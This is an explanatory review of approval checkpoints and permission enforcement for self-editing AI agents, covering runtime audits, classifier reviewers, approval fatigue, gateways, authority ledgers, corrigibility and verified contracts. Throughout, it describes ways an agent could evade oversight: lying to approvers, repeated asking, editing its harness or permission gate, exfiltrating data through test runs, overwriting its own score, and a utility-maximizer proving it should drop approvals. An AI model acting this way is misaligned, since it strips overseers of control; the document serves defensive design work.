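Developers usually build on a runtime, which is a library or platform that can pause and resume an agent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, testing nine and reading the released code of the tenth. They could measure whether approval was tied to the exact call for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a fourth passed unless someone could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, the call could change after approval and before execution, for instance because the runtime read the arguments from saved state when it resumed.

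Five mechanisms ran an approved call twice if someone restored an earlier state. The researchers could measure flooding in seven runtimes. None of the seven limited the number of approval requests within a run, and in five of them a single model reply created 20 pending approvals. Careful developers can close several of these gaps. But runtimes that pass structured arguments generally leave the developer to write the approval prompt, so the code that renders it is in the harness, where an editor can change it. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, whose code is proprietary.

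### What a trusted prompt changed

The researchers also tested 15 language models from nine companies as approvers. Each model judged 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones that looked suspicious. The models caught 30% of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted prompt. In one case, the agent added a recipient to an email without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email based on the description but refused it when they saw the real list of recipients.

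With the trusted prompt, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none before. The test materials had dummy text where the body of an email should have been, and 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals gave this as a reason. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The dummy text explains little of the improvement in catching bad requests, because the models would still have caught 92% even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

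No people took part in the study; the researchers simulated human approvers with simple programs and chose their error rates. In one test the agent lied about what it was doing, and 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the agent's description. The trusted prompt lowered the rate to 3% for a simulated approver that compared every field with the task. The rate stayed at 54% for one that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen, and fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation. The 15 language models behaved more like the careful approver, and removing the explanation hardly changed their decisions.

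Asking for approval on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over using a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. The two designs gave the same result in 137 of 140 scenario comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions. But none of the experiments tampered with the machine's display, so the phone had little chance to help. If a self-editing agent can change the code that draws the prompt, the phone may matter a great deal.

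An agent could also get approval by asking repeatedly. Without limits, this always worked on the simulated approver. With a cap on the number of requests and a lockout after three refusals, it still worked 45% to 60% of the time. Limits give the approver fewer chances to make a mistake, but they don't make the approver better at judging each request.

### How people respond to prompts

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested real people and found a smaller benefit from showing the exact call. Eighty volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each group of 20 saw a different prompt.

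| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing people the exact arguments helped, but they still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. In many cases the arguments could not have revealed the problem. In the study's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier. A hash would tie the approval to that exact file, but the user would still be deceived.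 Arranging the facts around the consequence seems to help, but the groups were so small that the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

Those volunteers knew that their job was to judge requests. In everyday use, people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% a few months later. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are for routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

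Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making automatic review the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may well do better. But low stakes alone wouldn't explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

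Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. People who carefully reviewed the agent's code did this almost as often as everyone else (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

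Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues checked whether heavier use explained this, and the gap remained. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. People who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

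Approval fatigue can mislead an agent that learns from its own logs. If the logs show 50 approvals of the same command and no refusals, removing the approval step looks like an obvious improvement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness instead of a stable preference. In that case, the agent would be permanently removing the step because someone had stopped paying attention.

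Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't solve this by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. People who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the excess actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that came up for a decision.

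### Putting a classifier in the user's place

Vendors have responded with automatic reviewers such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks every action except file reads, edits within the project and a few pre-approved actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick yes-or-no pass clears most actions, and a slower pass reasons about whatever the quick one flags. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The default rules also block the agent from changing its own permission settings, so they would cover some harness edits.

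Anthropic published the first three error rates below in its account of how it built auto mode, and the last two when it made auto mode the default.

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless call | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Let the action through | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Let the action through | 5.7% |
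| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Let the command through | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | Let the attack through | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to approvals, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic calls such cues "approval-shaped evidence". This is the same kind of binding failure as the late fee, except that a model makes the mistake when interpreting a sentence.

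Vague requests make the problem much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old experiment files without being told whose. The permission classifiers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Stronger models did not reliably do better. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put the action out of scope appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results, so the classifiers had no access to it.

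Once the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the three classifiers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the full tasks with that sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will seldom state the scope so completely. Some errors remained for a different reason. Codex's reviewer rates both authorization and risk, and it approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, mostly because the damage seemed limited.

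### Whether a classifier's yes is a human approval

One argument for counting the classifier's approval as the user's is that the user delegated the decision by turning on auto mode and writing its rules, much as a manager lets staff spend up to a limit. The classifier can also meet most of the seven properties, since it can run outside the agent's reach and judge the exact call. If the purpose of approval is to prevent harm, a person's reflexive click hardly deserves more weight than a model's considered judgement, and the classifier did far better than the testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands.

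The opposing argument is that a classifier can only predict what the user would want, while asking the user settles it. When Yang's agents proposed deleting a colleague's files, the user could have supplied the missing rule in a second. The claim that users delegated their approval is also weak when auto mode is the default, because many users will never have chosen it. The vendors describe automated review as a replacement for the user's approval. According to Claude Code Docs, the classifier "reviews actions instead of you", and OpenAI's *Auto-review* uses the words "replaces manual approval". Microsoft's toolkit does not let a model's output satisfy a step that requires a person.

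The opposing side is right that approval by a classifier, however good, does not satisfy a rule that requires a person's decision. An edit that switches a session to auto mode therefore removes a human checkpoint, even though a classifier still reviews every payment. Whether the rule should require a person is a separate question, and the evidence on harm matters more there.

In Anthropic's experiment, requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. But the danger was clear from the commands themselves, and classifiers are best at catching commands like that. A person adds more when the decision depends on something only they know, such as whose files the agent may delete or whether the company really owes the late fee.

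A person may also approve actions that a classifier was right to flag. In another of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. If every referral had counted as a refusal, none of the seven would have run, but three actions that the task required would also have been blocked. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and an ask rule for those few actions would send them to a person even in auto mode.

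## Keeping enforcement outside the code the agent can edit

An ask rule for production changes sends them to a person only while the rule exists and some program still applies it. An agent that can edit its harness may be able to change both. The standard answer in computer security is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, and it has to meet three requirements:

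- The system invokes it on every attempt. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and the mediation invariant comes from it.
- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

A permission gate inside an editable harness can have three problems. An edit can add a tool that bypasses the gate, as happened with the batch of calendar invitations, or it can rewrite the gate. And if the gate runs in the same program as everything else, any line of that program might change the variables the gate reads, so a reviewer has to check the whole harness again after every edit.

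*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle of complete mediation to agents, under which the system should check each tool call when it happens instead of trusting a broad credential the agent received at the start. The model that chooses an action, the user who wanted it, the program that holds the credentials and the service that carries it out may all be separate. This creates a risk of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide authority uses it for someone who lacks that authority. The paper reviews 89 sources and identifies runtime enforcement as one of the two main gaps in agent authorization.

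### What has to be out of reach

The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For approval checkpoints it includes at least these five:

| Component | What an edit could do if it reached the component |
|---|---|
| The permission gate | Let an action run without asking |
| The gate's rules, including the list of protected effects | Move deployments to the allow list |
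| Credentials, such as the key to a bank account | Pay through a new tool that never calls the gate |
| The tests that judge harness edits | Drop the test that expects a prompt |
| The log writer | Record an approval that nobody gave |

The store of used approvals and the code that draws the confirmation prompt also belong outside the code the agent can edit, for the reasons Kodathala and his co-authors gave.

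Existing self-editing systems protect only part of this list. The write blocks in Agentic Harness Engineering protected the score, which makes sense for a benchmark, where no one's money is at stake. If a company's payment system used the same design, the editing agent could still change the middleware, including any permission gate in it.

If the harness holds the bank's key, mediation depends on all harness code that contacts the bank calling the gate first. Giving the key only to the gate removes that dependence, because the bank will refuse any request that an edited harness sends directly.

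### Protected files and managed settings

Current coding agents mostly start by protecting files. Claude Code protects a list of paths that includes its own settings folder, the repository's internal data, and the startup files that a shell runs automatically. An ordinary allow rule in a settings file cannot pre-approve a write to these paths. According to Claude Code Docs, the permission mode determines how the write is handled. The manual and `acceptEdits` modes prompt the user, `dontAsk` refuses the write, `auto` sends it to the classifier, and `bypassPermissions` lets it through.

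Interactive sessions start in auto mode, so a model normally approves or blocks the agent's edits to its own settings. A developer can require a person's approval instead by adding an ask rule for those files.

Even when the user gets a prompt, one of the answers is "Yes, and allow Claude to edit its own settings for this session". If the user chooses it, later edits to the settings folder go through without another prompt, so one approval covers an unlimited number of changes to the gate's rules that the user has not seen. The documented purpose of the list is to prevent accidental corruption, and it is probably adequate for that.

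The list also covers only particular files. Suppose a team keeps its own agent's harness in an ordinary source folder and has Claude Code improve it. Auto mode reviews edits inside the working directory only if they touch a protected path, so Claude Code could change the harness's permission gate without review.

Managed settings let an administrator deploy permission rules that user settings, project settings and command-line arguments cannot override. Anthropic also offers a switch that makes managed settings the only settings source of permission rules, and others that disable the auto and bypass modes.

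Managed settings also help prevent mods from overriding permission rules. Mods are Claude Code extensions that can answer permission checks. If a machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses and skip the prompt that an ask rule would have produced. With either in place, deny and ask rules hold by default. The usual statement that deny rules always win is therefore true only in some installations, and an agent that helped its user install a mod could weaken a rule without editing it.

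Managed settings protect the rules but not the program that applies them, which runs on the same machine as the agent. They would also offer little protection against an agent running with administrator rights.

### Sandboxes and gateways

An operating-system sandbox limits which files and network addresses a process can access, regardless of what the process is trying to do. This makes it more robust than a rule that matches the text of a command, which Anthropic warns "isn't a security boundary around the program". The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's other tools.

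A sandbox does not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. If it lets the agent connect to the bank, it allows a payment of $9,500 as well as one of $120. Turning on a sandbox can also remove a checkpoint. With the default settings, Claude Code runs sandboxed shell commands without asking, even if the user has an ask rule for the whole shell tool, because the sandbox boundary replaces that prompt. Plan mode is an exception, and a rule for a specific command, such as pushing code, still produces a prompt. An edit that enables the sandbox tightens security in most respects, but a user who relied on prompts to see every command will no longer see them all.

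A gateway can make the finer distinction. It runs on a separate machine or under a separate account, holds the credentials, and carries out protected effects on the agent's behalf. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a version called an effect broker. The broker receives the identity of the harness version making the request, a complete description of the effect, its cost, and a request number. It checks these and commits the effect in one indivisible step, and the agent cannot choose which facts the broker considers. If the agent repeats a request with the same number and contents, the broker returns the original receipt and charges nothing more. If the number is the same but the contents differ, the broker refuses the request.

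| Form | What a harness edit cannot change | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected files | The listed settings files, unless the user or a classifier agrees | Harness code kept in any other folder |
| Managed settings | The rules an administrator has set | The program that applies them |
| Operating-system sandbox | Which files and addresses a shell command can reach | Everything inside that boundary |
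| Gateway with the credentials | The check on each effect that needs those credentials | Effects that need none, such as deleting a local file |

The gateway is the only one of the four that comes close to a reference monitor for payments, deployments and email, but local files still need a sandbox. The gateway is also prone to the confused deputy problem. It may hold the whole company's bank key while acting for one department's agent, so it has to check whose authority each request relies on.

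*Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a production coding harness that combines restricted tools, validation, cooperative protocols and human control instead of relying on a single policy engine. People approve one exact version of a plan, then one exact commit for the test environment, and they keep control of the final merge and the production release. Such a mixture can work well, but it is harder to verify than one small component, and the cooperative protocols work only if the agent follows them.

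### A ceiling that edits cannot raise

Suppose a gateway is in place and the agent behind it keeps changing. Zhang and Zhang ask how much of the user's original permission should carry over to the changed agent. In their model, a grant fixes three things when the user issues it:

- The effect ceiling *B* is the set of all protected effects that the grant could ever allow.
- The active authority *P* is the part of *B* that the agent can use now.
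- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant survives.

The system may shrink *P* at any time. To enlarge it, or to swap one permission for another, the system needs whatever evidence the grant specified, such as a record of passing tests. Either way, the monitor applies a clamp:

*P* = *P*_proposed ∩ *B*.

Suppose a user allows a coding agent to edit a repository, run the tests and, once it has earned some trust, deploy to a staging server. Then *B* = {edit, test, stage}, and at the start *P* = {edit, test}. After a harness edit, the runtime proposes {edit, test, stage, production}. If the evidence is good enough, the clamp yields {edit, test, stage}. The agent can now deploy to staging, but deploying to production would need a new grant, which only the user can issue. Approval of a single payment is the smallest grant of this kind, because *B* contains only that payment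 and the agent can make it only once.

The envelope separately defines which changes to the agent the user accepts. A user might accept new skills and better prompts but not a different model provider or a new approval policy. If a change falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if *P* is still within *B*. Although the effects would be no larger than before, the user did not authorize the changed agent.

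Similarly, Claude Code applies a repository's allow rules only after the user has said they trust the folder, but it applies the repository's deny and ask rules immediately because they only restrict the agent.

The proof that edits cannot push effects past the ceiling is short. Let *S* be the current state, including the harness version. For an action *a*, let Req(*a*) be the set of effects that the monitor sees the agent requesting, and Eff(*S*, *a*) the set that really occurs. Zhang and Zhang assume that Req(*a*) covers everything that occurs. The monitor admits the action only if Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*, and the clamp keeps *P* inside *B*. Therefore

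Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

If every protected effect passes through the monitor, then every protected effect lies within *B*. This holds after any number of edits, because no edit can change *B*.

A self-improving agent produces a lot of evidence in its own favour. Zhang and Zhang let this evidence change *P* but never *B*. If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, for instance by raising its own test scores, *P* offers no security beyond *B*, because an agent under an attacker's control could do the same. *P* may still prevent honest mistakes. A firm limit below *B* requires at least one condition for changing *P* that the agent cannot bring about, such as a person's signature or an evaluation it cannot run on itself.

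Under "earned autonomy" schemes, an agent gains freedom as its record improves. If good performance eventually removes the last limit, and the agent can generate that performance record, the scheme's guarantees are no stronger on the first day than at its final stage.

### Where the premises can fail

The harness version appears in only one term of the proof, Eff(*S*, *a*), and that is where an edit can do the most damage. In an example from Zhang and Zhang, a user lets an agent read a repository, change its source files and run tests. A harness edit then adds a network service, and the harness reloads its configuration without notifying the monitor. When the agent next asks to run the tests, the monitor approves the request as a local test run, which the grant allows. The test runner then sends its output to the new service, so data leaves the machine. This can happen on every run, without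 limit.

The monitor applied its rules correctly, nobody tampered with it, and every action passed through it. It failed because its model of what a test run does was wrong, so strengthening those three properties would not help. Notifying the monitor of each edit is a start, but it must also determine what each edit changes. A sandbox that denies the test process network access is more reliable because it keeps the monitor's model correct about network traffic, whatever the harness contains.

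The calendar tool violated the premise of complete mediation when it sent invitations directly through the mail service. Giving the mail credentials only to a gateway restores complete mediation for mail, but someone has to do the same for each of the other services.

The clamp covers only the agent's own authority, so Zhang and Zhang add the premise that a helper agent may receive only authority that its parent holds and its subtask requires. An edit that speeds up work by starting five helpers with the session's full credentials would violate this premise.

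The monitor must also be beyond the agent's control, which a separate account or machine can provide. It must still apply its admission rule correctly, and the practical reason for keeping it small is that bugs could prevent this.

A harder problem is that two permitted edits can be harmful in combination. For example, one edit might add a software dependency and another might change a configuration file, and together they could open a network path that neither would open alone. The envelope checks each kind of change separately, so it would accept both. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main open problem in their model. They report no experiments, but they would first measure whether the enforcement in real products detects changes to the agent at all.

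### Several successors to one grant

Self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive of versions instead of a single lineage, so a ceiling on each version's resource use does not cap their total. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend at most 100 units and run in one production slot. It produces two successors, each with a harmless change of a permitted kind. Both inherit the original grant, so together they can spend 200 units and run in two slots.

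Approvals can multiply in the same way. If both successors inherit an unused approval for the printer's invoice, each can pay $120 under it. Successors can also combine different permissions. If one keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to contact outsiders, they can later cooperate to do something that no single grant allowed.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger outside all the versions, which divides authority among them instead of copying it. If the versions so far have spent *c* units and each live version *i* has *b*ᵢ left, the ledger maintains

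*c* + Σ *b*ᵢ ≤ 100.

An agent that has spent 25 units could leave 40 to one successor and 35 to the other, but not 75 to each. The ledger handles each kind of succession as one indivisible step:

- In a replacement, the old version loses its authority at the moment the new one gains it. A crash halfway through cannot leave both active.
- In a fork, the old version stops and its successors share what it had left. In the prototype, only one of them can receive any given type of effect.
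- In a rollback, the restored code counts as a new version and needs a new authorization, even if it is identical to the old code byte for byte. Spent money stays spent.

Rolling back the code does not roll back the ledger. This rule addresses a fault that Kodathala and his co-authors found in several agent runtimes, where restoring an earlier state let an approved call run twice. If the user revokes an ancestor's authority, every descendant that depends on it loses its authority at the next check, including any that were offline when the user revoked it. A new version cannot approve itself, because the ledger requires evidence from a party that the proposer does not control.

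Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it got all 32 right. A separate ceiling on each version got 29 right, missing the copied budget and two violations involving ancestry. A rule that required new authorization after any code change got 18 right, because it refused every successor, harmless or not. They wrote simplified versions of these two alternatives themselves and also chose the cases, so the perfect score mainly shows that the prototype implements its design. In another test, they killed the process at 16 points during a replacement, and it always recovered to a state with exactly one active version.

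The researchers also tried the ledger on the public code of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). A script used the DGM's own editing tool to make one change that they had written in advance, and the changed copy started in a new process. The broker accepted the new version and refused the old one. Replaying the 32 cases around that copy again gave 32 correct decisions.

This is a small test. No model wrote the edit, and the DGM's evolution loop never ran, because it needs outside model services, network access and benchmark files. The broker ran separately from the DGM. The prototype also does not verify who is calling it, which a real deployment would have to do. It is still unknown how well the ledger would work over 80 rounds of edits by a model optimizing for a higher score.

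### Who may change the gate

Gates themselves sometimes need to change, for example when someone finds a bug, the company adopts a new payment service, or a prompt turns out to be confusing. Fu and colleagues propose that self-editing systems get a person's approval before applying any edit that alters permission boundaries, network access, credential handling, deployment behaviour or human-review requirements. They also propose that the system try each candidate edit in a sandbox, check it against a fixed set of regression tests, and record the reason for the change.

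The rule only restricts activating changes, so the editor can still propose them. Fu and his co-authors expect it to suggest changes to permission rules, and one of their examples is an editor that adds a human approval step before risky commands. A model that has read thousands of run records may well notice a missing checkpoint before any person does, but it shouldn't decide whether its version of the checkpoint goes live.

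*Loop Engineering* is stricter and does not let the agent handle permission logic, payment logic, database migrations or destructive cleanup on its own. It calls these limits "deliberate responsibility boundaries, not missing features". In Zhang and Zhang's model, the monitor blocks protected actions until a change to enforcement has gone through the outside update path.

All of these depend on recognizing which edits affect the gate, which is difficult. Sorting edits by file name would have missed the batch-payment edit, and reviewers and model auditors make mistakes when they sort edits by their effect on behaviour. Moving enforcement outside the harness makes the sorting much easier. If a gateway requires a separate approval for each payment, no edit to the loop can remove that requirement. The edits that need a person's approval are then mostly those to the gateway, its rules, its credentials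 and the sandbox's settings, all of which are in known places.

The approval should satisfy the same invariants as any other. It should name the exact version of the gate, expire, and cover only one change, which rules out answers such as "allow for this session". It should probably also come from someone other than the developer who is tired of the prompts. Managed settings make this possible because the administrator who sets the rules doesn't have to be the person who gets the prompts.

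### What a fixed boundary costs

A boundary blocks some improvements. An editor might discover a better confirmation prompt, or a way to show two invoices on one screen with a separate approval for each, but a person must review either change before it goes live. Freezing all middleware because it might contain a gate would also have lost the gain that middleware brought in Agentic Harness Engineering. Keeping the gate in a separate component lets the rest of the middleware change freely.

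Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If an agent often built itself new tools, its sandbox would need frequent reconfiguration.

Protecting too much of the harness brings back the constant prompting that people learn to click through. If every file is protected, the user will see dozens of requests about formatting and error messages, and the one that weakens the gate will look much like the rest. Zhang and Zhang face the same tradeoff with the ceiling *B*, which guarantees little if set high but keeps interrupting useful work if set low. They offer no general method for setting it.

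Requiring approval for changes to the gate still takes little of a reviewer's time compared with requiring it for actions. Candidates running in an isolated test environment need no approval, because nothing they do there is a protected effect. If every round of Lin and his co-authors' loop had changed the gate and gone straight into use, a person would have had ten edits to read, or one if only the final version had gone live. That one edit would have been larger and harder to read, so it may be worth approving changes to the gate separately from everything else. Someone who gets a few such requests a week has time to study them, unlike someone facing the fiftieth prompt in a coding session.

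## Proving that edited agent code obeys its rules

Even a person with time to study a change to the gate can misjudge it. A mathematical proof can give stronger assurance because it covers every possible run of the edited code, including runs nobody thought to test. The idea of a program that rewrites itself only after a proof predates language models, and recent systems apply a more modest version of it to agents.

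### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the machine deals with the outside world, while another, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. The starting code includes axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*. Typically, *u* is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

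*u*(*s*, Env) = E[ Σ *r*(τ) | *s*, Env ], summed from τ = now to *T*.

Here *s* is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ. Computing time counts as a cost. The searcher produces candidate rewrites along with proofs about them, and it carries out a rewrite only after proving this "target theorem":

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep the current code).

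Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the theorem compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. The proof also accounts for any further rewrites the new code would make.

The machine has to skip some useful rewrites because they have no proof or because the searcher can't find one in time. For an approval step, this failure is safe because the old code stays in place.

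The proof protects an approval step only if *u* gives that step some value. Suppose such a machine pays a company's invoices. It earns 1 point for each payment and loses 0.1 points for each hour it waits for a person's approval. The person takes an hour to answer and refuses 5% of the invoices. With the approval step, an invoice is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 points on average. Without it, an invoice is worth 1 point. The machine could prove that removing the step raises its expected utility, and would then remove it.

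The designers could add a penalty of 0.5 points for each unapproved payment. Such a payment would be worth 0.5 points, so the machine would keep asking for approval. But if the person took five hours to answer, an invoice with approval would be worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points, and the machine could again prove that it should stop asking.

A separate constraint avoids this trade-off. Before each rewrite, the machine would have to prove that utility rises and that every run of the new code satisfies the six invariants. It could then not adopt code that skips an approval, however much delay that would save. The proof must also cover later rewrites, because a rewrite can replace the proof searcher. If the new searcher required only the utility proof, the next rewrite could remove the approval step.

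### Preserving correction in successors

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this problem for an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Their definition also requires the agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Arbital, an online reference work, extends the requirement to agents that hand part of their thinking to outside systems.

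Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only successors that obey the button, and should pursue its ordinary goals within these limits. A simple candidate uses the ordinary goals when nobody presses the button and rewards shutting down when somebody does. The agent then gains by preventing the press if the reward is too low, and by causing it if the reward is too high. Making the two cases equally valuable to the agent removes both incentives in their simple model, but an agent that doesn't care about the button also has no reason to build it into its successors. They knew of no utility function that met all the requirements.

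The score that guides a harness editor can similarly reward bad edits. If the score drops with each refused request, the editor can raise it by making the prompts more reassuring. The editor can also raise a score that increases with each request by asking about everything.

Soares and colleagues also argue against penalties for bad behaviour, because a penalty gives a capable agent a reason to search for bad behaviour that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. A proof requirement has a similar weakness. An editor that maximizes a score subject to a constraint will tend to find whatever the constraint leaves out, even if it isn't trying to escape control.

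*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a rational agent would keep its goals despite being free to change them. In one of the paper's models, the agent chooses with each action both what to do in the world and which utility function to use from then on. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent then gets a perfect score without needing to play chess.

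"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a modification would change its later behaviour and judges that future by its current utility function. The chess player that exploits the bug fails the second condition because it judges the future by the new function. The Gödel machine meets the second condition because it may change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one.

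The planted edit that overwrote an agent's measured accuracy with 1.0 works much like the chess bug. A self-editing system can guard against such edits by scoring each one with the evaluator from before the edit. But the theorem applies to agents that optimize perfectly, which language models do not, and it shows that such agents keep whatever goals they started with. If those goals never included approvals, a perfectly rational agent would continue to leave them out.

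### Contracts around model calls

*SEVerA* (Self-Evolving Verified Agents; Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof only that the new agent obeys a fixed set of rules, whereas the Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is the best available option. SEVerA uses ordinary tests to decide how good the new agent is. A language model called the planner writes and revises the agent programs in a restricted form of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

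The user states the rules as a contract. The precondition Φ describes valid inputs and the postcondition Ψ describes acceptable outputs. An agent program *f* must satisfy

for every input *x*: Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Nobody can prove much about what a language model will write, so every model call goes inside a wrapper with its own contract. The wrapper is a rejection sampler, which means that it keeps drawing answers until one passes a check:

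1. A small program builds the prompt from the inputs and any errors in the last attempt.
2. The model answers.
3. A checker evaluates the call's postcondition on that answer. If the postcondition holds, the wrapper returns the answer.
4. Otherwise, the checker lists the conditions that failed and the wrapper tries again, up to five attempts in all.
5. If every attempt fails, the wrapper returns the output of a fallback, which is an ordinary program that calls no model.

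The proof that the wrapper satisfies its contract has two cases. If the output came from the model, it passed the checker, which evaluates the postcondition exactly. If it came from the fallback, Dafny has already proved that the fallback satisfies the postcondition on every valid input. Neither case depends on the model's parameters, so the contract still holds if someone retrains or replaces the model.

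Dafny then checks the whole program. It uses only the contract of each wrapped call and tries to prove Ψ for every path through the code. If the proof fails, the planner gets the error and tries again. The system scores the verified programs on training tasks and uses the results to guide the next round. If the model's weights are available, the system can also train the model to pass its checks more often.

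### A refund rule, step by step

Instructions in a prompt are a weak way to enforce a rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its system prompt, but still tried to send a refund to PayPal when a customer who had paid by credit card asked for it.

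Their checker, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of tool calls. One of its rules forbids the agent to read an order before it has identified the customer. Developers write such a rule as a `before` clause, which names the restricted call, the earlier call that it needs, and the conditions on that earlier call. Adapted to refunds and written as a condition on the trace, the rule would be:

for every eⱼ = refund(*o*), ∃ *i* < *j*: eᵢ = lookup(*c*) and owner(*o*) = *c*.

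Here refund(*o*) is a call to refund order *o*, and lookup(*c*) is a search by email address that found customer *c*. Agent-C gets the owner of the order from the shop's records, not from the model. When the model proposes a refund, Agent-C adds the call to the trace, turns the rule into a logical formula, and has an SMT solver check the result. For an order that belongs to a customer called Mia, the outcomes would be:

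| Earlier calls | Refund call |
|---|---|
| None | Refused, because there was no lookup |
| Lookup returned "user not found" | Refused, because the lookup failed |
| Lookup returned Omar | Refused, because the order is not Omar's |
| Lookup returned Mia | Allowed |

Agent-C works while the agent runs, so an edit that stopped calling it would remove the protection. Banerjee and colleagues close this gap by making Agent-C's check the postcondition of the whole agent program. Its output *r* is a list of tool calls, and the program must guarantee

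`ensures agentCCheckList(r, tool_trace, domain)`

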